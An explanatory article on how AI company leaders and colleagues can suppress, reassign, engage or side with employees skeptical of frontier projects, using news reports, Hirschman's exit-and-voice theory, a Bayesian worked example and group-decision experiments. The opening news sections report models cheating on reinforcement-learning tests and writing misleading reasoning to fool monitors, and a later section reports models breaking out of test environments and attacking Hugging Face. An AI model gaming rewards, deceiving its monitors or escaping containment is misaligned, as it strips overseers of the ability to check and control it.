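# Dissent inside AI development teams: suppressing, reassigning, engaging or siding with skeptics of a frontier project

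## Who are the skeptics in an AI project, and what can those who answer them do?

Dissent in an organisation is disagreement with its course that a member expresses to someone inside or outside it. In companies that develop artificial intelligence, it often concerns a frontier project, an effort to build a system at least as capable as the best that exist. Some people who work on these projects doubt that the system is safe, that it will work, or that anyone ought to build it. They are skeptics whether or not they speak up. An executive, a team lead or sometimes a colleague then has to decide how to treat the skeptic. This responder may well share the doubt, which makes the decision harder.

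On 24 November 2026, the news site Axios reported a disagreement of this sort at two leading developers, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their newest models, which were far more powerful than anything on sale. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, which would leave public release possible. Others discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, or wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

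Two technical worries lay behind the dispute. The first was that models can cheat on tests. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and receives a reward when it passes a test. A more capable model finds more ways to collect the reward without doing the intended task, some of which get around the safety rules. The second worry was that this cheating is becoming harder to detect. One check has been to make the model write out its reasoning step by step for a monitor to read. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models now show less of their reasoning and sometimes write a misleading version that satisfies the monitor. If the sources are right, a clean test result is weaker evidence than it used to be, and two competent researchers can look at the same result and disagree about whether the model is safe.

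Both companies replied. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. On internal use, Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training, that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for one recent model to allow for more security. On 18 November, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily halted the training of some systems and delayed its model GPT-6.1 Astra. It has also introduced Control Room, a system that lets it monitor and stop the computing jobs its models run internally.

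The number of people who hold the skeptical views is unknown. Mills's "more than two dozen" sources include people outside the two companies, so the figure is not a count of worried employees, although *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026) gives it as "dozens of employees". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, allowed that some of the alarm might be public relations, but some of it looked to him like genuine fear. People who talk to reporters are probably more worried than those who don't, and outsiders can't check what the sources say about the models while the models remain closed. The charge that executives will choose profit over safety is the least settled part. The Axios report contains no executive's answer to that charge, as IBTimes UK noted in *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

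Some of the people who answer skeptics in an AI project are at least partly skeptics themselves. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* described a tension between workers who fear the risks and managers who want to keep their place in the race. A late release can lose customers and a technical lead to a rival. People have also used unreleased models to get remarkable results. An Anthropic mathematician, for example, used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Yet some of the people in charge have voiced the skeptics' worries. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that the large developers agree in advance on a level of capability beyond which further progress would require additional safety guarantees. No binding agreement exists, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, called the proposal the most important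 thing OpenAI had published in a while. Anthropic's alignment lead, whose field is making models act as their developers intend, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

### Three kinds of doubt

Some skeptics doubt that a system is safe, like the researcher who told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Others doubt that it will work, or that it will work as its makers claim. NBC Los Angeles reported in *AI research takes a backseat to profits* that OpenAI released a model in April 2025 although some expert testers had said its behaviour felt "off", and that the company later conceded this had been the wrong call. Skeptics may also object to a system's purpose or use, however well it performs. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon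 analyse drone footage.

Someone answering a skeptic needs to know what the skeptic doubts, because different doubts call for different responses. An experiment can often show whether a system works. Experiments are less conclusive about danger, since the skeptic may fear exactly the behaviour that a model would hide during a test. No test result will persuade someone who objects to helping an army. Doubts about whether a system works can also add to worries about its danger. Marcus thinks the danger comes from giving unreliable models access to the internet, and that "powerful" is too vague a word to describe the problem.

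### Speaking, leaving and saying nothing

Skeptics act on their doubts in different ways, and anyone who answers them without telling these apart will misjudge people. Private disagreement reaches only friends, family or co-workers who can't change anything, so management doesn't hear it and may conclude that nobody objects. Internal dissent reaches someone with a say over the project, for instance through a memo to a team lead or an objection at a release meeting. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, either inside the company, such as a board member, or outside it, such as a regulator. Leaking means passing confidential information to outsiders without permission, whatever the motive. Resignation means leaving the company, either silently or with a public warning like the one Jacob Coxon gave when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

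These overlap, since a document that reaches a regulator can be both a leak and an act of whistleblowing. The boundary between leaking and ordinary work can also be disputed. CBS News's *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* reports OpenAI's claim that three safety researchers it fired in autumn 2026 had broken its rules on sensitive information. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports the researchers' response that their outside contacts fell within their mandate.

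The best-known account of such choices is the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Members of a declining organisation, or customers of a declining firm, can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or try to change things, which he called voice. They can also stay and say nothing. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave, so voice has more time to work.

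Easy exit can weaken voice, meaning members' efforts to change an organisation from within. When an organisation gets worse, the members who notice first and mind most are often those with somewhere better to go. After they leave, there are fewer complaints and leaders feel less pressure to fix anything. In one of Hirschman's examples, as summarised by Washington Monthly, private schools drew away the parents who would otherwise have pushed for reform of public schools. Leaders may even welcome such departures. Hirschman wrote that those who run a lazy monopoly may have "an interest in creating some limited opportunities for exit" for their more troublesome critics.

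Hirschman was mostly writing about customers and citizens, but his argument can be applied to AI companies. A safety researcher who can find a job at a rival within weeks has less reason to argue a disagreement through, and an executive who finds the researcher tiresome has less reason to prevent the departure. If each company loses its doubters to the others and hires theirs, none of them notices a loss. Hirschman described the same thing happening when dissatisfied customers move between equally poor suppliers.

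Hirschman later decided that he had understated the case for voice. In a follow-up essay from 1974, reprinted as *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1980), he looked for conditions that lead people to speak up instead of leaving. One is that the public interest is at stake. Customers switch brands when food tastes worse but protest when it endangers health, because working for a public cause can feel like a reward rather than a chore. Another is that neither side knows the solution. When a producer does not yet know how to supply what people want, a complaint provides detail that a silent departure does not. Both conditions fit a frontier project, where the harm would fall on the public and the developers have not found the controls they need. Hirschman also observed that people who want a change often keep quiet and hope that someone else will take the trouble and risk of asking for it, so a quiet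 team may not be a contented one.

*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later article on the debate that Hirschman began, disputes the view that a way out drains an organisation of its critics. It argues that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily and when they cannot leave at all, but less so in between. Many AI researchers are probably in that middle position, because a rival would hire them but leaving could mean giving up shares, colleagues and access to the models that worry them. The disagreement is narrower than it looks. An outside offer strengthens a skeptic who raises the objection first and keeps the offer in reserve, but it does nothing for the people who remain if the skeptic simply leaves.

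### The responder's position

What people can do in response to a skeptic depends on their rank. An executive can delay a release, stop a training run or change the rules for everyone. But executives also answer to a board, investors and customers, and they learn about the models largely from summaries. Several employees of frontier companies told Mills that their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. A team lead has less power over the project and seldom sets a release date, but has more power over the skeptic, because the lead assigns tasks, writes performance reviews and decides which objections to pass on to management and how to word them. A colleague has no authority over the project or the skeptic but can still rerun the skeptic's test, support the objection in a meeting or ignore it, and others who are wondering whether to speak will notice that choice.

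Someone who answers a skeptic and shares the doubt risks losing a good deal of influence by saying so, because that influence depends on the trust of people who want the project to continue. Leaving the company ends most of it. Employees also owe their employer confidentiality and honest work, and being worried does not release them from those duties, although a grave enough danger may outweigh them.

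Staff who hold shares also have money at stake, since they gain if the project succeeds and may lose if the public becomes alarmed. They therefore have some reason to double-check the reassuring arguments if they find them persuasive. On the morning of the Axios report, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial public offering price for the first time, according to a Yahoo Finance story relayed by IBTimes UK, though nothing shows that the report caused the fall.

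A responder who doubts the project also has only some of the relevant information. A lead who has watched one model deceive one monitor may not know what the security team has since fixed, what a rival is about to release or what the board has already decided. The chief executive may know all of that but never have read the transcript of the deception. Neither can judge the danger well alone, so both have reason to compare what they know before they act.

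### Four responses

Whatever the rank, the possible answers to a skeptic come down to four.

- Suppression is ignoring, restricting, threatening or removing skeptics so that nobody hears their doubt or it has no effect. Its aim is to keep the project on schedule and the staff behind it.
- Reassignment is moving skeptics to other work, another reporting line or another team while keeping them employed. The responder hopes to end the friction on the project without losing a capable person.
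- Engagement is examining the skeptic's claim through a process that can change the decision. It should establish whether the skeptic is right while there is still time to act on the answer, so a meeting at which management listens politely to objections after fixing the launch date does not count.
- Siding is endorsing the skeptics' claim, privately or publicly, and using one's own standing or power for it. The point is to lend weight to people who cannot change the project by themselves.

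Responders can combine these responses. A lead might move a skeptic to a testing team and order a review of the skeptic's claim in the same week. An executive might side with the skeptics privately and forbid them to talk to anyone outside. A responder can also accept a claim and remove the person who made it.

Marcus holds that companies should never release a model without an internal consensus that it is safe, which would give each skeptic something close to a veto. Managers would have to engage with doubters, either persuading them or meeting their objections, before releasing anything. But managers would also have a motive to reassign or dismiss doubters before a release came up for decision, and one skeptic who was wrong and wouldn't change their mind could hold back a safe model indefinitely.

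Doing nothing about an objection usually suppresses it, even though it can look neutral. A frontier project has a timetable, and the work goes ahead as planned if nobody takes up the objection. A lead who thanks the skeptic, promises to think about it and lets a month go by has, in effect, decided against the skeptic, and the rest of the team can see that objecting achieves little. A responder can stay out of it without suppressing anything when someone else with the power to act is already examining the claim.

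## How much is a skeptic's warning worth?

Anyone who engages with a skeptic's objection still has to decide how much to believe it. Skeptics are sometimes wrong, and a company that stopped work to check every worry would finish very little. It helps to treat a warning as evidence, like a medical test result. A positive result is strong evidence of illness if sick people often test positive and healthy people seldom do. Likewise, the weight of a warning depends on how much more often the skeptic objects when something is wrong than when nothing is.

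### One skeptic and one release

Suppose a team is about to release a model, and before anyone has spoken the team lead puts the chance of a serious flaw at 5%. A researcher on the team will object with probability 60% if the flaw exists. The researcher also worries about sound models, and will object to one of those with probability 15%. The numbers are only an illustration. Over 4,000 such releases, they would work out like this:

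| | Researcher objects | Researcher says nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Sound model | 570 | 3,230 | 3,800 |
| Total | 690 | 3,310 | 4,000 |

Of the 690 objections, 120 concern a flawed model, so an objection should raise the lead's estimate of a flaw from 5% to about 17%. Silence should lower it to 2.4% (80 out of 3,310). Bayes's rule gives the same answer without the table. The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 19. An objection is four times as likely with the flaw as without it, so the odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Statisticians call that factor of four the likelihood ratio. If the researcher objected to nine models in ten whether or not they were flawed, the ratio would be 1 and the lead would learn nothing from an objection.

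At 17% the researcher is still probably wrong, but the decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a pause does 1 unit of harm and always finds and fixes the flaw if there is one, while an unfixed flaw does 15 units. Releasing without a pause then has an expected harm of 15 times the probability of a flaw, so pausing is better whenever that probability is above 1/15, or 6.7%. The lead's original 5% is below that threshold and 17% is well above it.

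The expected loss per decision is 0.75 if the lead always releases and 1 if the lead always pauses. Pausing only when the researcher objects reduces it to about 0.47, more than a third below the loss from always releasing, even though the researcher is a rather unreliable skeptic. Over 4,000 decisions, the 690 pauses add a loss of 690 and the 80 missed flaws add 1,200, for a total of 1,890.

It won't feel that way to the lead. In 570 of the 690 pauses, or about five out of six, the team stops work and finds nothing. Someone with that record in front of them could easily decide that the researcher raises false alarms and stop listening, which would put the expected cost back up to 0.75.

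With everything else unchanged, the conclusion holds for any starting estimate between about 1.8% and 13%, not just 5%. In that range, the lead should pause after an objection and release without one. Above 13%, the lead should pause even if the researcher says nothing. A lead might start that high if some models now mislead their monitors, as Mills's sources say.

### Fear, repetition and large teams

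Now suppose that staff are afraid to object, and that fear halves both rates, to 30% and 7.5%. The ratio is still four to one, so an objection that reaches the lead is as strong a sign of a flaw as before. But over 4,000 releases the lead hears only 345 objections, and 140 flawed models go out instead of 80. The expected cost rises to about 0.61. Silence also becomes weaker evidence of safety, because when nobody objects, 3.8% of models are flawed rather than 2.4%. Research on employee silence addresses how common such fear is.

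A second objection can add as much evidence as the first or none, depending on how independent it is. If another researcher with the same habits examines the model separately and also objects, the odds of a flaw quadruple again, to 16 to 19, or a chance of about 46%. If the second researcher only read the first one's memo and trusts its author, the chance stays at 17%. Most real cases probably lie in between, since colleagues see the same logs and talk to each other, so the lead should ask how the second researcher came to object. If the second researcher examines the model independently and raises no objection, the chance falls only to 9%, which is still high enough to justify a pause.

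In a large team, the lead needs to know how many people object, because somebody nearly always does. If twenty researchers each decide independently and at the original rates, at least one of them will object to a sound model 96% of the time. Learning only that someone objected would then raise the chance of a flaw from 5% to about 5.2%, which would not justify a pause. A flawed model would draw about twelve objections on average, and a sound model about three.

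### What the example leaves out

Nobody knows these inputs for a catastrophic risk, because there have not been 4,000 comparable releases from which to count how many ended badly and how often the skeptics had objected beforehand.

A larger loss makes this worse. If an unfixed flaw causes a loss of 1,500 instead of 15, pausing is the better choice once the probability of a flaw exceeds about 0.07%, and the lead should pause even when the researcher says nothing. A different lead, who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, should release either way, because the objection raises it only to about four in a million. The two leads could agree completely about how good the skeptic is and still disagree about what to do, because they start from different estimates of the risk, and one person's objection won't settle that difference.

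A pause may also miss a real flaw. If the team's checks would catch it only half the time, pausing is worthwhile when the probability of a flaw is above 13%, and a single objection is still enough to justify it. If they would catch it one time in three, the threshold rises to 20% and a single objection is no longer enough. A low detection rate is quite possible if the model behaves differently during tests, so the lead has a reason to look for better tests before deciding how long to pause.

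The example is unfair to skeptics because it counts only the unit lost when the team pauses over a mistaken objection and finds nothing. An objection can also change how the rest of the team thinks, and psychologists have tested whether that makes groups decide better.

### Do groups decide better when somebody disagrees?

One reason to let a group decide is that each member knows something the others don't. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether groups use this knowledge. They put psychology students into groups of four and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, B and C had four each, and all three had four bad points each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good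 ones, so A looked poor to each person even though the group together had the full description.

When every member had read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A, compared with only 18% of 38 groups when the good points were scattered. This happened even though Stasser and Titus had told the students that others in the group might know things they didn't. Talking mostly strengthened what people already believed. Among students whose descriptions all leaned towards B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

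Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. A fact that four people know is more likely to come up than one that only one person knows, because any of the four can mention it. People also tend to mention facts that favour the choice they have already made. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, gave groups of three a similar puzzle about which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. The quality of the decision depended only on how much of the unshared information the members discussed.

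Disagreement did not help groups choose A, though Stasser and Titus had expected it to. Of the groups given descriptions meant to split them between B and C, 12% chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose members leaned towards B. The difference is small enough to be chance.

Twenty-one years later, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) used a better design in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Slanted descriptions in the earlier experiment had often failed to split opinion as intended, so the researchers first asked each student for a preference and then used the answers to form the groups. The students, in 135 groups of three, had to hire an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others each had four good and six bad. But each member saw only some of these points, selected so that the best candidate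 looked worse than the rest.

When all three members initially preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) found the best one. When members disagreed but none of them preferred the best candidate, 12 of 46 groups (26%) found it. When they disagreed and one of them preferred the best candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did. All 19 groups whose members had read all the information found the best candidate. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Members of one unanimous group compared preferences, found that they matched and stopped without mentioning any facts.

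The most interesting figure is the 26%, because everyone in those groups was wrong at the start. Disagreement made them talk longer, and as they talked they discovered the merits of a candidate nobody had favoured. It is also the least certain figure, because its difference from 7% was only just statistically significant. The 62% is hard to interpret for another reason. The experimenters couldn't randomly assign who would prefer the best candidate, so the students who saw that candidate's merits on thin evidence may simply have been better judges. Even with such a student in the group, 16 of the 42 groups chose wrongly.

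An earlier experiment from the same circle of researchers found less benefit from lone dissenters. In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001), groups of three students chose among three candidates for a professorship. According to Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, none of the unanimous groups found the best candidate, and groups with a single dissenter did so only 5% of the time. Groups in which each member preferred a different candidate succeeded 50% of the time, but one member of each such group had favored the best candidate from the start.

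The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has studied how hearing a minority view, even a mistaken one, affects people. In *Modelling courage* (Nemeth and Chiles, 1988), people in groups of four judged the colour of blue slides while one member called them green. The same people later judged red slides while a majority kept calling them orange. Those who had heard a dissenter were much less likely to go along with the majority, and those whose dissenter had been consistent resisted it almost completely. In *Creative problem solving as a result of majority vs minority influence* (Nemeth and Wachtler, 1983), people looked for hidden figures in a pattern. Those who heard a minority's answer went on to find answers the minority had not offered, most of them correct.

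The dissenter may have to persist. For *Exposure to Dissent and Recall of Information* (1990), Nemeth, Mayseless and colleagues played lists of words to 66 students and told some of them what others in their group had noticed first. Students who were told three times that one person had noticed something different later recalled 60% of the words, compared with 48% for students who received no such report and 39% for those told three times that a majority had noticed something different. Hearing about the disagreement once made no significant difference.

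Some of this held up when other researchers tested it. Martin and Hewstone (1999), in *Minority influence and optimal problem-solving*, showed people a problem with one of three solutions, then gave them a similar problem to solve. People were more likely to find the best answer to the new problem if a minority had backed the solution they were shown, whichever of the three it was. However, Nemeth's prediction about majorities failed.

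A later summary of this research, *Minority Influence Theory*, credits dissenters with stimulating creative thought "even when they are wrong". That is a fair reading of the experiments, but a wrong minority can also mislead. Nemeth and colleagues describe an older study in which two people in a group of six kept calling blue slides green, and the other four then gave the same wrong answer about 8% of the time. So the experiments are a reason to hear a skeptic out, but not necessarily to do what the skeptic asks. The dissenters in these experiments also seemed to mean what they said, so a devil's advocate, whose job is to object, may not have the same effect.

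### Students and AI researchers

How much of this applies to an AI laboratory is a matter of judgment. The settings are similar in that different people across the company know different things about a model, and people in a release meeting can easily spend an hour discussing what everyone has already read.

The experiments differ greatly from a release meeting, though. The students' facts were true, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that their job was to find out which. Nobody can give a release meeting that assurance. The students also had no boss in the room and no shares, and the prize for a right answer was a place in a raffle for CD vouchers. Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that members of real groups often compete with each other, which the classic experiments leave out. A team that wants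 to ship and a team that wants another month of testing both have reasons to withhold some facts.

These differences probably make a laboratory worse than a student group at pooling what it knows. Others suggest it would do better. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify the suspect in a case. When each member held clues that nobody else had, groups that included people who knew each other did better than groups of strangers. Colleagues in a laboratory usually know each other. They can also reread the logs, run another test and meet again, whereas the students had to work from memory in a single sitting. Overall, the direction of these findings is easier to trust than the percentages.

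### Why not simply defer to skeptics?

People who urge leaders to listen to dissenters usually tell stories about dissenters who were right. A post about lone dissent on the blog of the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning lists Copernicus, Galileo, Martin Luther King, Rosa Parks and Nelson Mandela, among others. People who stood alone against their colleagues and were mistaken are forgotten, so they don't get onto such lists. In the worked example, people would remember the 120 objections that proved correct and forget the 570 that did not, so a reader of history would think that skeptics are always right.

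Selective memory can also make skeptics seem less reliable than they are. If a team acts on a warning and fixes the flaw, no disaster follows to make the warning memorable, but a manager whose project was paused several times for nothing remembers each pause. Admirers of dissenters and impatient managers both need to know what share of all objections proved correct, and neither group does. A team can find out only by recording objections when people make them, before anyone knows the outcome.

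A senior, confident skeptic can still be wrong. Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, thought the atomic bomb project was a great folly. According to Digital History's *Decision Making*, he told Truman, "The bomb will never go off, and I speak as an expert in explosives." Atomic bombs exploded in the New Mexico desert in July 1945 and over two Japanese cities that August. Leahy did know about explosives, but experience with conventional charges was a poor guide to a bomb that worked by nuclear fission. He later condemned the killing of civilians, and the bomb's success doesn't answer that separate objection to its use.

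Always deferring to skeptics would go at least as far as the near-veto that Marcus proposes, and with twenty researchers, hardly any sound model would be released. The unilateralist's curse is a similar problem that arises when several people can each act alone. Under such a rule, people would also learn that objections succeed, so someone who wanted to delay a rival team's project could object without believing it was flawed. That would raise the rate of objections to sound models above 15%, and every sincere objection would then be weaker evidence of a flaw.

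### What makes a warning weightier

A feature of a warning makes it more credible if that feature is common in true warnings and rare in false ones. The features below are not based on experiments, but readers can check them against this standard.

A specific claim is usually worth more than a general one. Skeptics can say "this model could be dangerous" of a sound model about as easily as of a flawed one. It is much harder to say of a sound model that it wrote one plan for its monitor and carried out another, and to name the runs where this happened. A specific claim also gives the team somewhere to look, so they are more likely to find any problem during a pause. But detail can make a claim more convincing without making it true, so the lead has to check the details.

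A warning is worth much more if the skeptic has seen the data. Suppose the researcher has read the logs and therefore objects to only 5% of sound models instead of 15%, while still catching 60% of the flaws. An objection now raises the chance of a flaw to 39%. Someone who knows the model only from office talk might object to 30% of flawed models and 25% of sound ones. That person's objection raises the chance to only about 6%, which is too low to justify a pause. Leahy's warning was specific, but he was judging the bomb by what he knew of other weapons. A responder should be careful about discounting a warning for lack of access, because the company often decides who sees the data. Managers who keep skeptics away from the data and then dismiss them as uninformed are criticizing a weakness they caused.

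A warning also carries more weight when the speaker stands to lose something by giving it. An employee who argues for a delay that would lower the value of their own shares probably means it. But sincere people can be mistaken, and the prospect of a loss makes warnings more reliable only if it deters people who are less certain more than those who are certain. In the example, fear halved both rates, so an objection was no stronger evidence of a flaw than before. If fear instead cut objections to sound models from 15% to 5% and objections to flawed ones from 60% to 40%, an objection would raise the chance of a flaw to 30% rather than 17%. Yet the expected loss per decision would be about 0.52, worse than the original 0.47, because more flaws would go unreported. So a responder can reasonably give extra weight to a warning from someone who stood to lose by giving it, but should not penalize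 people for warnings in order to make the warnings more reliable.

Finally, a skeptic's warning deserves more weight if they say what would change their mind. A researcher might say, "If the model behaves the same way when it has no sign that anyone is watching, I'll withdraw the objection." Someone who would object whatever the evidence has little reason to make such an offer. The offer can also shorten the pause, because the team knows which test to run. Some honest skeptics can't make it because they object to the system's purpose or fear behaviour that a model would hide in any test, and it would be unfair to discount their warnings for that. Those who fear hidden behaviour can often still name a result that would make them less worried. Where a test exists, the lead should say in advance which result would stop the release. Otherwise the lead and the skeptic will probably argue afterwards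 about what the result means.

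## What does suppressing skeptics do to a project?

Executives who restrict dissent on a frontier project usually have reasons, some of them good. The best is preventing theft. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee who had faced charges of stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI material on behalf of China, according to a Reuters story carried by NDTV. That October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge, still unproven, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

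Leaks are usually less damaging than theft, but rivals can also read a leaked memo in the newspaper. Researchers who expect their words to be leaked to the press will also say less in meetings. Executives have other reasons to suppress dissent that are unrelated to secrecy. A team gets little done if people keep reopening decisions, morale may fall when respected colleagues call the work dangerous, and rivals keep working while people inside the company argue.

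### Limits on disclosure and limits on disagreement

Theft and leaks justify rules about who may share what information with whom, but not limits on disagreement, because a researcher can tell the chief executive that a model is unsafe without giving a secret to anyone outside. Even the industry's internal critics mostly accept limits on disclosure. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter asking for freedom to raise concerns about risk "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected".

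In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders distinguished trade secrets from other confidential information. He defined trade secrets as information about how systems work that another organisation could use to copy them. Confidential information is a much larger category that includes internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. A company can protect trade secrets strictly and still let people talk about much of the rest. Some facts will be hard to classify, though. A description of how a model got past its monitor would warn the public, but it might also help someone attack the monitor.

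The other three reasons would justify limits on disagreement itself, if they were strong enough. Endlessly reopening decisions is a real problem, but a team can deal with it by reopening them only for new evidence, and people will then need a way to bring that evidence. Morale is a weaker reason, since staff who keep quiet about a danger still know about it. *Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence* (Vakola and Bouradas, 2005), an exploratory study, found that the climate around speaking up was associated with employees' commitment and job satisfaction, although this doesn't show which causes the other.

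Competition is harder to dismiss. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" in so close a race. Competition can be a reason to overrule skeptics more often, but not to silence them. In the earlier worked example, one objection put the chance of a flaw at 17%, enough to justify a pause. If a rival's progress makes the pause three times as harmful, the threshold for pausing rises to 20% and the lead should release the model despite the objection. But a second, independent objection would justify a pause even at the higher threshold, so the lead still needs to hear the first.

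### From ignoring a warning to removing the person

Ignoring a warning is the mildest form of suppression. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, two employees emailed top executives warning that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. According to the New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

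The newspaper saw the messages, so there is good evidence that executives received a warning. We can only guess whether better monitoring would have stopped the attack. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took every security concern seriously, had internal channels for safety reports and had acted at once on flaws that outside researchers found. Some of those researchers told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first disregarded them.

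Five people told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Most of the company's code was in one repository, so anyone with access could read the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and showed it to board members after a hacker took details about GPT-4. Some of those who complained came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

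OpenAI disputes much of this. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in security, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. One of Reuters' sources said that in August 2026 a senior executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. Employees whose warnings led to a quick fix would have had little reason to call a reporter, so the five sources can't show how often management listened.

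These skeptics wanted more secrecy. An executive who ignored them to move faster also weakened the company's best argument for restricting what employees disclose. But if secrecy keeps researchers from seeing as much of each other's work, they will find fewer of each other's mistakes.

A company can also restrict what its researchers publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, left in September 2025 after concluding it had become difficult to publish high-quality research there. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cites four unnamed people who said a pullback in such research had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economics team. In a parting message, Cunningham described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. He declined to comment to WIRED.

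Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI had to act as a responsible leader. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* paraphrases him as saying that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems. Briefly's summary of the story, *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, notes that the company also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research.

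Kwon had a point, since a company has no duty to pay for every study its economists propose, and declining to publish a weak paper isn't suppression. But if the company chose papers by their conclusions, readers would see a favourable paper whether AI was helping the economy or harming it, so they would learn very little from it. Readers can't check whether this is happening, because they never see the papers the company holds back.

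Contracts can silence people even after they leave. From at least 2019, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise not to disparage the company, and its documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity (shares already earned) of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign and told the news site Vox about the terms. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause embarrassed him. But employees deciding whether to criticise the company couldn't know that it wouldn't use the clause.

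*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared a few weeks after Vox's report. Its signatories asked AI companies for four things:

- no agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no threats to vested equity because of such criticism
- a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
- a culture that lets staff raise concerns publicly, within the limits of trade secrecy
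- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Four of the thirteen signatories still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed by name while employed at a frontier company.

Some readers found the letter short on detail. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in an accompanying newspaper interview was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer also suggested that the agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, the agreements not only discouraged criticism but also kept the critics who did speak out from giving specifics.

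OpenAI says it has since reversed its policy on exit agreements, as Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reported, and it set up an anonymous hotline. The Decoder noted that it had also formed a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. These changes partly meet the first two requests, but the company runs the hotline itself, and the signatories had asked for a route to regulators and independent experts. California has also given some of these employees legal protection.

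The most severe way to suppress skeptics is to remove them. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote a paper about large language models with the linguist Emily Bender and others. They warned about the energy these models use, the prejudices in their training text and how easily readers mistake fluent text for understanding. Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions, including an explanation of who had reviewed the paper, and said that if they were not met she would agree on a date to leave. Google answered that it accepted her resignation immediately, and also objected to an email in which she had criticised the company to colleagues.

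Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran its AI division, said that she had resigned. He also said that the paper overlooked relevant research and that she had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline. Neither disputes that she had offered to leave at a later date and that Google chose the day she left. Outsiders can't easily tell how much the stated reasons mattered, as with OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang in autumn 2026.

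If Google wanted the paper to get less attention, it failed. Thousands of its employees and outside academics signed a protest, and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the departure had led some staff to question their place at the company. The paper came out in March 2021 and became one of the best known in its field. But people only hear about attempts at suppression that fail, so this case is weak evidence of how often they succeed.

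### How one person's treatment silences others

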